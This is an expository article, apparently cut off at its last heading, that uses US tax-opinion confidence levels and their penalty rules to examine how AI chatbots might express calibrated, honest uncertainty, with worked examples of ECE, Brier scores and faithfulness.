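# Standardized verbal confidence levels as a model for honest AI uncertainty

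## Probability words, calibration and the case for a fixed scale

A standardized verbal confidence level is a phrase with an agreed meaning that a speaker uses to state how sure they are of something. American tax lawyers use a set of them. A lawyer who writes that a position will "more likely than not" hold up means its chance is above 50 percent, and a "should" opinion expresses more confidence than that. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and reviewers of medical evidence have their own scales. AI chatbots use many of the same words without agreed meanings, and one proposal for making their answers more honest is to give them a scale like the lawyers'.

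Someone with mild depression asks a chatbot for a definite statement on whether saffron tea works, and the chatbot replies that it may support mood but cannot replace proper treatment. This reply paraphrases a criterion from *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains a medical model by scoring its answers against lists of such criteria, so by that standard it is a good answer. (Before that training, the model gave a definite answer that overstated how well the tea compares with antidepressants.) But the reader cannot tell what "may" means here. Perhaps the tea helps one drinker in three, or perhaps there is a 30 percent chance that it helps everybody and otherwise it helps nobody. The trials could be encouraging but few, or they could be clear and the chatbot's grasp of them poor. The developer could also have rewarded caution on every health question, in which case the chatbot would have said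 "may" whatever the evidence was.

In GRADE, a system medical reviewers use to rate evidence, "may" marks low-certainty evidence and "probably" marks moderate certainty. While revising these wordings, Santesso, Glenton and colleagues surveyed 110 people who write or use medical reviews (*GRADE guidelines 26*, 2019). Some respondents objected that a reader could take "may" as "may or may not", but the working group kept it. The saffron drinker cannot tell whether the chatbot's "may" follows the GRADE convention.

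A chatbot hedges in words because of how developers train the language model behind it. The model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Developers train it first on an enormous body of human writing, in which people mostly express doubt in words and seldom in percentages, and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that the first stage produces little doubt of any kind because so much internet text has an authoritative tone, and that developers therefore have to teach hedging by example. But the examples are fixed in advance, while the right hedge depends on what the particular model has learned. If an example teaches a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it has learned, the model learns a false hedge.

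### Hedges, probability words and confidence levels

A *hedge* is wording that weakens a statement to show doubt, such as "I am not very sure". Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, trace the idea to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that category membership is often a matter of degree and that hedges make category boundaries fuzzier or less fuzzy. A *probability word* is a word or phrase that expresses how likely something is, such as "likely", "possible" or "almost certainly".

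Many hedges don't include a probability, so someone has to decide what number to assign them. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual methods. A system might convert "I am not very sure" to 0.3 by using a hand-written rule or by asking a second model. A single number is probably too precise. When Terranova and colleagues asked ten English speakers to give lower and upper bounds for how confident an AI seemed in each of 80 answers, the average range was about 23 percentage points wide.

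A *confidence level* is one named step on an agreed scale of certainty. "Likely" in a chatbot's answer is just a probability word, because no agreed scale defines it. The same word is a confidence level in the 2013 climate report used as an example in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), because the report's publisher had defined it as 66 to 100 percent.

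### Calibration and informativeness

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. A model is calibrated at 70 percent, for example, if seven in ten of the answers it labels "70 percent" are right. If $C$ is the stated confidence and $Z$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, perfect calibration means $\Pr(Z=1 \mid C) = C$.

The standard measure of how far a model falls short is *expected calibration error* (ECE). In the form that Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give, one sorts $N$ answers into $B$ bins by stated confidence and computes

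$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average stated confidence. Zero is perfect. A published scale supplies the bins ready-made, one per level, although the formula also needs a number for each level and some levels (the "should" opinion, for one) have no official number.

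The *Brier score* works answer by answer. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence $c_j$ and the outcome $z_j$:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - z_j)^2$$

Lower is better. An answer stated at 90 percent costs 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

A major limitation of calibration is that perfectly calibrated labels can give a reader no help in deciding which answers to double-check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Fifty are on familiar topics and have a 95 percent chance each of being right, and the other fifty have a 45 percent chance each. On average, 47.5 of the first group and 22.5 of the second will be right, for a total of 70. If the model labels every answer "70 percent likely", the labels are perfectly calibrated because the stated confidence matches the expected accuracy, but the near-certain answers carry the same label as the worse-than-even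 ones.

What the blanket label lacks is *informativeness*, the degree to which stated levels separate answers that are right from answers that are wrong. (Much of the literature calls this discrimination or resolution.) The Brier score does pick up the loss. If an answer's real chance of being right is $p$ and the model states $c$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

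The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on the stated confidence $c$. The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when $c = p$, so stating $p$ gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with that property a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one. With labels of 95 and 45 percent, the expected Brier score is the average of $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ and $0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.2475$, which is 0.1475. The blanket label is off by 0.25 on every answer, which adds $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ and raises the score to 0.21.

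Another model errs the other way. It labels the strong group 99 percent and the weak group 80 percent, which is the right order but too high in both cases. The last column below shows AUROC, a common measure of informativeness. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries a higher label than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

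| Labels for the strong and weak groups | ECE | Expected Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 95% and 45% | 0 | 0.1475 | 0.80 |
| 99% and 80% | 0.195 | 0.2096 | 0.80 |

The blanket label and the inflated labels get almost the same Brier score but have opposite faults, so the score alone can't show which fault is present. The difference matters because only the inflated labels can be corrected. Once the record shows that "99" means 95 and "80" means 45, anyone can translate them, but nobody can separate a blanket "70" back into two groups. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses similar toy cases to argue that calibration and discrimination are logically independent and that evaluators need to measure both.

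Signals from real models can also have similar calibration error but very different resolution, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's verbal confidence with an internal signal and a signal based on behavioral consensus. The three calibration errors were 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, which were statistically indistinguishable, yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of the verbal one. The comparison is rough because the pooled figures cover somewhat different questions for each signal. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an extreme case, a simulated estimator that output the same value for everything. It reached perfect ECE with a Brier score of 0.25, the same score as answering "50 percent" every time.

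When a model's confidence scores only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones, it has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with nearly perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut the error rate from 25 to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have had to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have lost about 28 percent. They put typical published results on factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85, so the 0.80 in the table is fairly ordinary.

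### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is how closely the certainty a model's words convey matches its *internal confidence*, rather than the facts. Internal confidence is an estimate of the model's chance of being right, taken from its token probabilities, repeated answers or internal states, and never from its wording.

Yona and colleagues use repeated answers. Put the same question to the model $k$ more times and let $m$ be the number of new answers that contradict the original one. Then

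$$\text{internal confidence} = \frac{k-m}{k}$$

If four of ten repeats contradict the original answer, internal confidence is 0.6. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the answer from its wording alone, which in practice a second language model estimates. Faithfulness is one minus the gap between the two numbers, averaged over the claims in the response. Suppose the model writes that a politician was "definitely" born in 1961, and the reader takes that as 0.95. With internal confidence at 0.6, the gap is 0.35 and faithfulness is 0.65. If the model had written "probably" and the reader had taken that as 0.6, faithfulness would have been at its maximum of 1.

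The politician's real birthday never enters the calculation. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten, and states it flatly, is fully faithful. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept them as the price of a goal they think developers can reach, since matching words to an internal signal does not require solving the problem of what is true. Their comparison is with a doctor, whom patients trust for keeping firm diagnoses apart from hunches and not for knowing everything. (The term is not settled. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, use "faithfulness" for how little the true outcome would surprise readers who had believed the wording, which is closer to calibration.)

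### Strength of evidence

Two people can both say "50 percent" when new evidence would change one estimate much more than the other. Van der Bles and colleagues describe someone who tosses a coin and covers it without looking. The probability of heads is one half. Learning that the coin was heads-up before the toss would raise it only to about 51 percent. A large change would require something like discovering that the coin has two heads.

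A pharmacologist might put the chance that a little-studied drug works at 50 percent because nobody has run a decent trial. If someone then runs one with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, Bayes' rule raises the pharmacologist's estimate to 94 percent after a positive result and lowers it to 17 percent after a negative one. The coin and the drug had the same probability but differed in *strength of evidence*, which is how much good evidence stands behind a probability, as distinct from how high it is.

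The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) draws a related distinction between the weight of evidence (how much there is) and its balance (which way it points), and notes that evidence can be balanced because it is scarce or because it conflicts. The pharmacologist might be at 50 percent because there are no trials, or because ten careful trials split five against five.

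In Daniel Ellsberg's problem, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. These people seem to be avoiding the bet whose odds they don't know.

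Anyone designing a scale has to decide whether its steps measure probability or the strength of the evidence. "More likely than not" in a tax opinion describes probability, while "may" in a GRADE review describes the evidence. Without that context, "may" could describe either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well models put predictions into words, using two separate seven-step lists. One ran from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain" for how probable an event was, and the other from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain" for how firm the estimate was.

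### The argument from the professions

The case for giving AI systems a fixed scale is an argument by analogy, with these premises:

1. Some professions have fixed the meaning of their confidence words and attached consequences to the choice of word. In tax practice, penalties and disclosure duties can depend on it.
2. Fixing the words and attaching the consequences made the words reliable, so that statements at a higher level hold up more often and each level holds up about as often as its definition implies.
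3. Readers take the meaning the writer intended.
4. A language model has a usable estimate of its own chance of being right, and its words can follow that estimate.
5. Someone other than the speaker can check the record, by collecting the stated levels, finding out which statements proved true and comparing the two.
6. Someone bears a cost when the level is wrong.

The conclusion is that a published scale would make AI hedging better calibrated and open to checking.

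Several of these premises contain more than one claim. Tax lawyers may use fixed words and give accurate opinions without the words causing the accuracy, which could instead come from long training or a habit of declining to sign doubtful opinions. The premise about readers has to hold both for a client who pays for an opinion and has advisers to explain it, and for a stranger using a phone to ask about tea. The premise about the model's estimate claims both that the estimate is informative and that the model's words reflect it faithfully. If a model's only internal estimate is 70 percent for every answer, its words can match that estimate perfectly, but no choice of vocabulary will tell the reader which answers to doubt. Checking the record depends on what the checker computes, since ECE alone would give the blanket label a perfect score.

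The claims that a fixed scale would improve calibration and that it would make calibration open to checking also depend on different premises. The first requires that the causal claim about the professions carry over to machines and that the model have a usable estimate. The second requires only that the levels have public definitions and that somebody can look up the outcomes. A scale could therefore, in principle, let outsiders measure how accurate a model's hedges are without making them any more accurate.

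## What each level of a tax opinion means

A *tax position* is the way a taxpayer treats an item on a return, such as deducting a cost or leaving a payment received out of income. The law often doesn't settle whether a position is right, so American advisers rate its strength on a scale. The usual levels, from weakest to strongest, are "not frivolous", "reasonable basis", "realistic possibility of success", "substantial authority", "more likely than not", "should" and "will". Each describes how the position would fare on its legal merits if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) challenged it.

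The scale developed piecemeal. Some steps come from federal regulations, one from a bar association's ethics opinion, and the top two from custom. Current federal regulations assign a number to only one step, "more likely than not".

### The lower steps

"Not frivolous" comes from litigation. Under the model ethics rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), lawyers may argue a point in court only if they have a basis for it that is "not frivolous", and a good-faith argument for changing the law counts. The phrase has no official probability. In tax, it serves mostly as a baseline for the next level up.

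The Code of Federal Regulations defines "reasonable basis" in *Negligence or disregard of rules or regulations*, at section 1.6662-3(b)(3), again without giving a number. It is a "relatively high standard", "significantly higher than not frivolous", and a merely arguable claim doesn't meet it. A position generally meets the standard if it is reasonably based on one or more recognized legal sources.

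"Reasonable basis" used to be a lower standard. The ABA made it the ethical minimum for advice on tax returns in 1965. By 1984 the law professor Bernard Wolfman was describing it to a bar meeting as "anything you can articulate without laughing", according to *Lowering the Bar* (Ventry, 2022), a column first published in 2006. Under a 1985 regulation, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial authority* (2002), a position "arguable but fairly unlikely to prevail in court" had a reasonable basis. The stricter wording, which excludes positions that are merely arguable, applies to returns filed since December 2, 1998.

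The ABA's attempted replacement was "realistic possibility of success". In 1984, its tax lawyers proposed requiring a position to be "meritorious", with "a practical and realistic possibility of success". The ABA's ethics committee dropped "meritorious" and "practical" in Formal Opinion 85-352 of July 1985, which required only "some realistic possibility of success if the matter is litigated" and allowed lawyers to advise positions they expected to lose.

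A year later, a task force of the tax lawyers, the side that had lost the argument, put a number on the new phrase. It concluded that a 5 or 10 percent chance was too low, while a chance approaching one-third should pass. The ethics committee never reviewed this reading. Ventry calls it wishful thinking and argues that the opinion had merely restated "reasonable basis". Congress still adopted the phrase in 1989 for penalties on people who prepare returns, and the Treasury Department, which writes the tax regulations, then defined it as approximately a one-in-three chance or better, judged by someone who knows tax law and has analyzed the question well. Congress later made the preparer standard stricter, and the Treasury withdrew the definition (Rothman 2011, *Tax Opinion Practice*).

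"Realistic possibility" once had an official number but no longer does. The 2011 edition of the negligence regulation still referred readers to the preparer regulation for the phrase's meaning, although that passage by then defined "more likely than not". The phrase remains in the ABA opinion and in the accountants' professional standards. The accountants' standards require a member to have a good-faith belief in a realistic possibility of success where the tax authority has set no standard, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*.

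### Substantial authority

Congress introduced "substantial authority" in 1982 as a way for taxpayers to avoid a new penalty, and the definition in the 1985 regulation has barely changed. Under *Substantial understatement of income tax*, section 1.6662-4(d) of the Code of Federal Regulations, a position has substantial authority only if the weight of the legal sources supporting it "is substantial in relation to the weight of authorities supporting contrary treatment". The standard is stricter than "reasonable basis" and looser than "more likely than not", and it has no official percentage.

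Whether substantial authority exists depends on a comparison of legal sources. Unlike a forecast, among other differences, it doesn't depend on what the taxpayer believes. A taxpayer can have substantial authority without ever having looked for it, and a sincere but mistaken belief that it exists doesn't help.

Two opposed positions can also both have substantial authority. If two lines of careful court decisions point in opposite directions, each may be substantial relative to the other. Ventry and Borden (2014), in *Probability, Professionalism, and Protecting Taxpayers*, write that the sources favoring each position must "substantially" outweigh those against it, but that can't be right, since two opposed positions cannot each outweigh the other.

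The timing rule makes the standard even less like a forecast. A position meets it if substantial authority exists either when the taxpayer files or on the last day of the tax year. Suppose a position has substantial authority on December 31, the Supreme Court rejects it in February, and the taxpayer files in April. The position still meets the standard for that return, even though it has almost no chance of winning.

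### Weighing the authorities

The regulation has a closed list of what counts as an authority. It includes:

- statutes, regulations (even proposed ones) and tax treaties
- court cases
- reports of congressional committees and other records of what Congress intended
- revenue rulings, in which the IRS publishes its view of how the law applies to a set of facts
- private letter rulings, in which the IRS answers one taxpayer about that taxpayer's own transaction
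- various internal IRS memoranda, notices and press releases

Treatises, journal articles and the opinions of tax professionals are not on the list of authorities. The sources an opinion relies on can count as authority, but the opinion itself adds nothing to them. If it did, a taxpayer could create authority by buying an opinion, and a firm's confidence would count as evidence that the confidence was justified.

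In the 1980s, some of the ABA's tax lawyers thought the IRS had made this list too narrow. The 1985 version left out private letter rulings, proposed regulations and most internal memoranda, all of which the current version includes. A position could therefore have moved up a level without any change in the law, because more of the existing documents came to count.

An authority's weight depends on its relevance, its persuasiveness and the type of document. A case that shares some facts with the taxpayer's situation isn't particularly relevant if it differs on the facts that mattered. A source that explains how the law applies to the facts outweighs one that only states a conclusion. A revenue ruling outweighs a private letter ruling on the same issue, and a private letter ruling loses weight if the IRS has removed details that might have affected the answer. Private letter rulings and internal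 memoranda also lose weight as they age, and generally carry very little after ten years. The regulation has no such rule for statutes or court decisions, but a decision stops being an authority once a higher court overrules it.

A well-reasoned reading of the statute can be substantial authority on its own, as can a binding decision of the federal appeals court that would hear the taxpayer's case.

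Advisers must also ignore the chance that the IRS will never look. According to Ventry, the IRS examined only about 1.2 percent of returns at the low point in the mid-1980s. Take a position with a 10 percent chance on the merits. At that rate, its chance of getting through would have been

$$1 - 0.012 \times 0.90 \approx 0.989$$

or about 99 percent. If advisers could count the odds of escaping a tax examination, nearly every position would reach "will", and the scale would measure how busy the IRS was. The rule removes that factor by making the adviser assume a challenge.

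### More likely than not

Because "more likely than not" is a probability above 50 percent, two incompatible positions can't both reach it.

Return preparers face a different version of the standard. As The Tax Adviser quotes the regulation, a preparer meets it by analyzing the facts and authorities and, "in reliance upon that analysis", reasonably concluding in good faith that the chance exceeds 50 percent. A preparer who guesses 60 percent without doing the analysis fails, even if 60 percent is exactly right. One who analyzes the sources carefully and reasonably arrives at 55 percent can pass, even if a court later thinks the true chance was 45 percent. A reviewer would need the preparer's file to check whether the preparer met this standard, but would need to know how similar positions fared to check a plain probability.

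The scale therefore combines a comparison of sources (substantial authority), a probability (more likely than not) and a justified belief (the preparer's more likely than not). Both people and the regulations rank these standards in a single order, but a position doesn't move from one to the next just by becoming more probable.

Even the plain probability is hard to apply to very close questions, about which Rothman describes two schools of thought. One holds that either a proposition or its opposite must be more likely than not, so an adviser can always give an opinion. The other, to which Rothman leans, accepts the logic but holds that an adviser sometimes has no grounds for choosing a side, and that the honest answer is then "I just don't know." This is again the difference between probability and strength of evidence. The ABA's 1982 ethics opinion on marketed tax shelters did allow the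 lawyer to state that the probabilities were evenly divided.

When a tax question has three possible answers, even the best one may not be more likely than not to be correct. Suppose an adviser gives two ways of treating a transaction a 30 percent chance each and a third way 40 percent. For a short time after 2007, preparers needed "more likely than not" confidence in any position they didn't disclose, so a preparer in this situation risked a penalty for using any of the three without disclosing it.

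Some practitioners would solve this by borrowing a method from financial accounting, which ranks the outcomes from best to worst and adds up their probabilities until the total passes 50 percent. If a company has a 30 percent chance of saving \$100,000, a 30 percent chance of saving \$60,000 and a 40 percent chance of saving \$20,000, it can record \$60,000, because it has a 60 percent chance of saving at least that much. Rothman objects that legal answers often can't be ranked this way, because treating a partnership's income one way may help some partners and hurt others.

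### "Should" and "will"

No statute or regulation defines the top two levels. Smith points out in *Tax opinion confidence levels* that "should" has no direct connection to the tax code or regulations, while the levels below it all correspond to specific protections from penalties.

Rothman reports that most practitioners use "should" for a prediction made with confidence significantly above "more likely than not", but with "a not insignificant risk of being wrong". The word is an odd choice because in ordinary English it suggests what the law ought to be. Rothman also considers "should" among the least well defined of the levels. For a wide range of transactions, an adviser can easily reach "more likely than not" and rule out "will", but has to think hard about whether "should" applies.

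A "will" opinion is the strongest kind, but it is not a guarantee, because a judge could in theory decide anything. Rothman's test is whether there is any material risk of being wrong. An opinion fails that test if an adviser describing the transaction publicly to investors would feel bound to warn them that the tax treatment might fail. "Will" opinions often state the conclusion without the reasoning, on the theory that anything so clear needs no explanation, so a reader may get less reasoning with them than with less confident opinions.

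Law firms don't seem to use special procedures to keep the levels of opinion distinct. *Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies* (Hall and Cummings, 2022) presents a survey of fellows of the American College of Tax Counsel. Of the 74 who answered a question on approvals, 71 said their firm's requirements did not vary with the level of the opinion. Lawyers distinguish "should" from "more likely than not" mostly by a shared professional sense of the difference.

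### The percentages practitioners use

Tax lawyers are reluctant to put numbers on these words, but several have published them. *Tax Return Positions, Penalties, and Penalty Defenses* (Stults, Wiley and colleagues, 2022), a slide deck for a panel of tax practitioners, gives one of the fuller sets. Robert Wood, another tax lawyer, has published different figures for the same words. He puts "reasonable basis" at roughly a one-in-three chance in *Why Tax Opinions Are Valuable* (2011) and *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion Standards* (2019), but at 20 or 25 percent in *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before Filing Taxes* (2022).

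| Level | Official number today | Ventry and Borden | Stults and colleagues | Wood, 2019 | Wood, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not frivolous | None | 5–10% | Not given | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Reasonable basis | None | 10–20% | At least 20% | About 1 in 3 | 20% or 25% |
| Realistic possibility | None (formerly about 1 in 3) | More than 1 in 3 | At least 33% | Not listed | Not listed |
| Substantial authority | None | 40–50% | At least 40% | About 40% | About 40% |
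| More likely than not | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Should | None | Not given | At least 70% | About 60% or higher | About 60% |
| Will | None | Not given | At least 90% | 90% or better | Nearly assured |

The lists all put the levels in the same order, and they agree exactly on the one level that has an official number. On the others, they can disagree by a whole level. Ventry and Borden put 20 percent at the top of "reasonable basis", while Stults and colleagues put it at the bottom, so a position with a 15 percent chance of success has a reasonable basis on the first set of figures but not on the second. Wood's one-in-three figure for "reasonable basis" is the number others give for "realistic possibility", so it would merge two levels that most lists keep separate.

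The familiar 40 percent for "substantial authority" is also less firmly established than it looks. The Tax Adviser's *A substantial-authority scorecard and example for excluding Sec. 1202 gain* (2019) explains that people inferred a figure of about 40 from the neighboring levels, because the standard had to be stricter than one in three and looser than 50 percent. According to Ventry and Borden, a 1989 IRS task force put it at no less than 45 percent and ideally close to 51.

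"Should" matters most here, because clients pay for it and no official definition settles what probability it implies. A position with a 65 percent chance is a "should" on Wood's figures but only "more likely than not" on those of Stults and colleagues. If someone collected many "should" opinions and found that 65 percent of the positions held up, the lawyers would look well calibrated by Wood's figures and overconfident by the others. Standardizing the words hasn't settled which probabilities to check them against.

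A checker would also have to decide whether a level is a minimum or a range. For penalties it is a minimum, so a position that is 95 percent certain also has substantial authority. But clients usually want the strongest opinion they can get, so a client who receives only "more likely than not" will tend to infer that the lawyer couldn't reach "should". Based on Stults and colleagues' figures, that client would read the opinion as between 50 and 70 percent, although it literally means anything above 50.

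### One position from the bottom to the top

Advisers reach a level by adding up authorities, and a single document can move a position in both directions. The Tax Adviser's scorecard tracks the real question of whether an investment manager's share of a fund's profits qualifies for a tax exclusion on small-company stock. The statute was ambiguous, and the scorecard began at about 50 percent. The official introduction to a related regulation lowered the confidence level. A closer reading of the same introduction raised it to substantial authority, and an inconsistency in the introduction lowered it to a reasonable basis.

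In an invented case, a statute lets a business deduct the full cost of "machinery used in baking" in the year of purchase. A bakery buys a heated silo that stores and dries flour, and deducts its full cost. Each row below adds to the ones before it, and together they cover the whole scale.

| What the adviser finds | Level reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The statute, and a revenue ruling that a bakery's storage buildings don't qualify | Not frivolous | The bakery can argue that drying flour is part of baking, but so far it is only an argument |
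| A five-year-old private letter ruling allowing another bakery's heated sugar tank | Reasonable basis | One relevant source supports the deduction, though it concerns sugar and the IRS removed some facts |
| A trial court decision allowing a refrigerated dough tank | Realistic possibility | The court gave reasons, but dough changes more in a tank than flour does in a silo |
| A congressional committee report stating that the statute covers machines that condition ingredients | Substantial authority | The support is now substantial beside the ruling on storage buildings |
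| A trial court decision in another state rejecting a nearly identical silo | Back to realistic possibility | The closest case on the facts is now adverse |
| An appeals court reverses that decision and allows the silo | More likely than not | The adverse case no longer counts, and a reasoned favorable one replaces it, though it doesn't bind the bakery's own courts |
| A leading treatise and a famous law firm both agree with the bakery | Still more likely than not | Neither is an authority |
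| The IRS withdraws its old ruling and accepts silos that are "regularly" heated | Should | The main opponent has given way, but the bakery heats its silo for only half the year |
| Congress amends the statute, for the year in question, to include all flour silos | Will | The text now covers the silo plainly |

When the bakery first has substantial authority for its position, the IRS may well have substantial authority for its view that a silo is just storage. After the appeals court's decision, only the bakery's position is more likely than not to be upheld.

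Several of these placements are judgment calls. An adviser who found the appeals court especially persuasive might choose "should" immediately, while a cautious one might stay at "more likely than not" until the bakery heated its silo all year. Wood accepts that competent professionals can disagree about which of those two levels applies. If one reached "reasonable basis" and another "will", Wood would suspect that somebody had gotten the facts or the law wrong.

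## What penalties and duties depend on the level

Suppose the bakery's deduction for its silo cut its tax bill by \$100,000, and the IRS later disallows the deduction. The bakery owes the \$100,000 and interest, however confident its advisers were. It may also owe a penalty, depending mostly on how strong the position was and whether the bakery disclosed it when filing. Whoever prepared the return can owe a separate penalty under a similar test.

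Most of these rules depend on the actual strength of the position, not the word an adviser chose for it. The wording matters in a few cases, chiefly when a company relies on an opinion to defend a tax shelter.

### The taxpayer's penalty

Under section 6662 of the U.S. Code, *Imposition of accuracy-related penalty on underpayments*, a taxpayer pays an extra 20 percent of any underpayment that results from certain causes, including negligence and a "substantial understatement" of income tax. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds both \$5,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax. An ordinary corporation's is substantial if it exceeds either \$10 million or the larger of \$10,000 and 10 percent of the correct tax.

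Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an item with substantial authority counts as correctly reported for penalty purposes and is excluded from the understatement, although the taxpayer still owes the tax. A position with only a reasonable basis gets the same treatment if the taxpayer discloses the relevant facts, usually on a form attached to the return (Form 8275, or Form 8275-R for a position that contradicts a regulation). Disclosure doesn't help if the position lacks a reasonable basis or the taxpayer kept inadequate records.

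Assuming the bakery's understatement is substantial and the IRS changed nothing else on the return, the bakery owes no penalty if its position has substantial authority, or if it has a reasonable basis and was disclosed. If the position has a reasonable basis but was not disclosed, the penalty is 20 percent of \$100,000, or \$20,000.

Disclosure looks like free insurance, but it can draw the IRS's attention. Let $f$ be the chance that the position fails if the IRS examines it, $q$ the chance of a tax examination without disclosure and $r$ the chance with it. Ignoring interest and professional fees, the bakery's expected cost is $120{,}000\,qf$ dollars if it says nothing and $100{,}000\,rf$ if it discloses. Disclosure is cheaper only when

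$$r < 1.2\,q$$

If disclosing would raise the chance of an examination from 1.2 to 1.5 percent, a bakery that cares only about expected cost will not disclose. It will also want an adviser who can find substantial authority, because it can then skip the form without risking the penalty.

Under the size test, a corporation whose correct tax was \$2 million could make the same \$100,000 mistake without a substantial understatement, because its threshold would be \$200,000. The Tax Adviser's *The Accuracy-Related Penalty (Part I)* (2010) explains that a position with a reasonable basis isn't negligent either, so this corporation would owe no penalty on an undisclosed position unless the position also contradicted a rule or regulation. Only the smaller taxpayer pays \$20,000, even though the law and the quality of the advice are the same in both cases.

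### The preparer's penalty

Section 6694 of the U.S. tax code, *Understatement of taxpayer's liability by tax return preparer*, penalizes a preparer when an understatement comes from an "unreasonable position" that the preparer knew or should have known about. An ordinary position is unreasonable if it lacks substantial authority, but a position disclosed on the return needs only a reasonable basis. The penalty is \$1,000 or half of what the preparer earned from the return, whichever is greater.

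If the preparer was willful or reckless, the penalty rises to the greater of \$5,000 or 75 percent of the fee, so here it is \$7,500. A preparer who has already paid the lower \$5,000 penalty owes only the remaining \$2,500.

| Strength of the bakery's position | Disclosed? | Bakery's penalty | Preparer's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial authority | No | \$0 | \$0 |
| Reasonable basis | Yes | \$0 | \$0 |
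| Reasonable basis | No | \$20,000 | \$5,000 |
| No reasonable basis | Yes or no | \$20,000 | \$5,000 |

These figures assume that neither the bakery nor the preparer has a good excuse and that the preparer wasn't reckless.

Neither penalty rewards calibration. Suppose an adviser gives a "will" opinion on the silo deduction when its real chance is 45 percent, and the deduction fails. If the position had substantial authority, the adviser owes nothing under section 6694, just as if the adviser had said 45 percent. Unlike the Brier score, these penalties depend on whether a position clears a minimum. They give advisers a reason to keep weak positions off returns, but little reason to distinguish carefully between "more likely than not" and "should".

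### The 2007 and 2008 changes

Before 2007, a tax preparer paid a \$250 penalty for an undisclosed position that lacked a realistic possibility of success, which meant about a one-in-three chance. Clients needed substantial authority to avoid their own penalty, so preparers were held to a lower standard than their clients.

In May 2007, Congress reversed the order by requiring preparers to have a reasonable belief that an undisclosed position was more likely than not to succeed. It also replaced the flat \$250 penalty with the present formula, which raised the penalty on a \$10,000 fee twentyfold.

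A client could claim a position with a 45 percent chance of success and substantial authority without disclosing it and risk no penalty, but the preparer of the same return risked \$5,000. Disclosure would have protected the preparer, but it would not have helped the client, who was already safe, and it might have attracted a tax examination. The preparer therefore had a financial interest in recommending disclosure, and the client had good reason to refuse. The preparer also had a motive to raise the estimate from 45 percent to 51, which would have satisfied both of them but made the rating less accurate.

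In October 2008, Congress lowered the general standard to substantial authority, the same standard that applied to the client. It backdated the change to returns prepared after May 25, 2007, so for ordinary positions the new standard replaced the stricter one from its start. Congress kept "more likely than not" for tax shelters and reportable transactions.

### Tax shelters and reportable transactions

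Section 6662 defines a *tax shelter* as any plan or arrangement with "a significant purpose" of avoiding or evading federal income tax. Neither substantial authority nor disclosure removes a shelter item from the understatement. Part of the regulation still describes an older, more generous rule for individuals, which Congress removed from the statute in 2004. If the bakery's deduction had come from a shelter, the bakery would owe \$20,000 even with substantial authority, unless it could show reasonable cause. The preparer would need to reasonably believe that the position was more likely than not to succeed, even if it was disclosed.

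A *reportable transaction* is a deal that the Treasury requires taxpayers to report because of its potential for tax avoidance. The U.S. Code (2021) sets a separate penalty for reportable transactions that the IRS has specifically listed or that have a significant tax-avoidance purpose. The penalty is 20 percent of the understatement, or 30 percent if the taxpayer failed to disclose the deal properly. To claim reasonable cause, the taxpayer must have disclosed the deal, had substantial authority and reasonably believed that the treatment was more likely than not correct. An opinion can support that belief, but even a "will" opinion doesn't establish reasonable cause without disclosure.

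When the IRS disallows a tax benefit because the transaction lacked economic substance (roughly, it did nothing meaningful apart from saving tax), the taxpayer has no reasonable-cause defense, as OpenJurist's *26 U.S.C. § 6664* shows. The penalty is 20 percent if the taxpayer disclosed the facts and 40 percent otherwise, however confident the adviser was.

### Relying on an adviser

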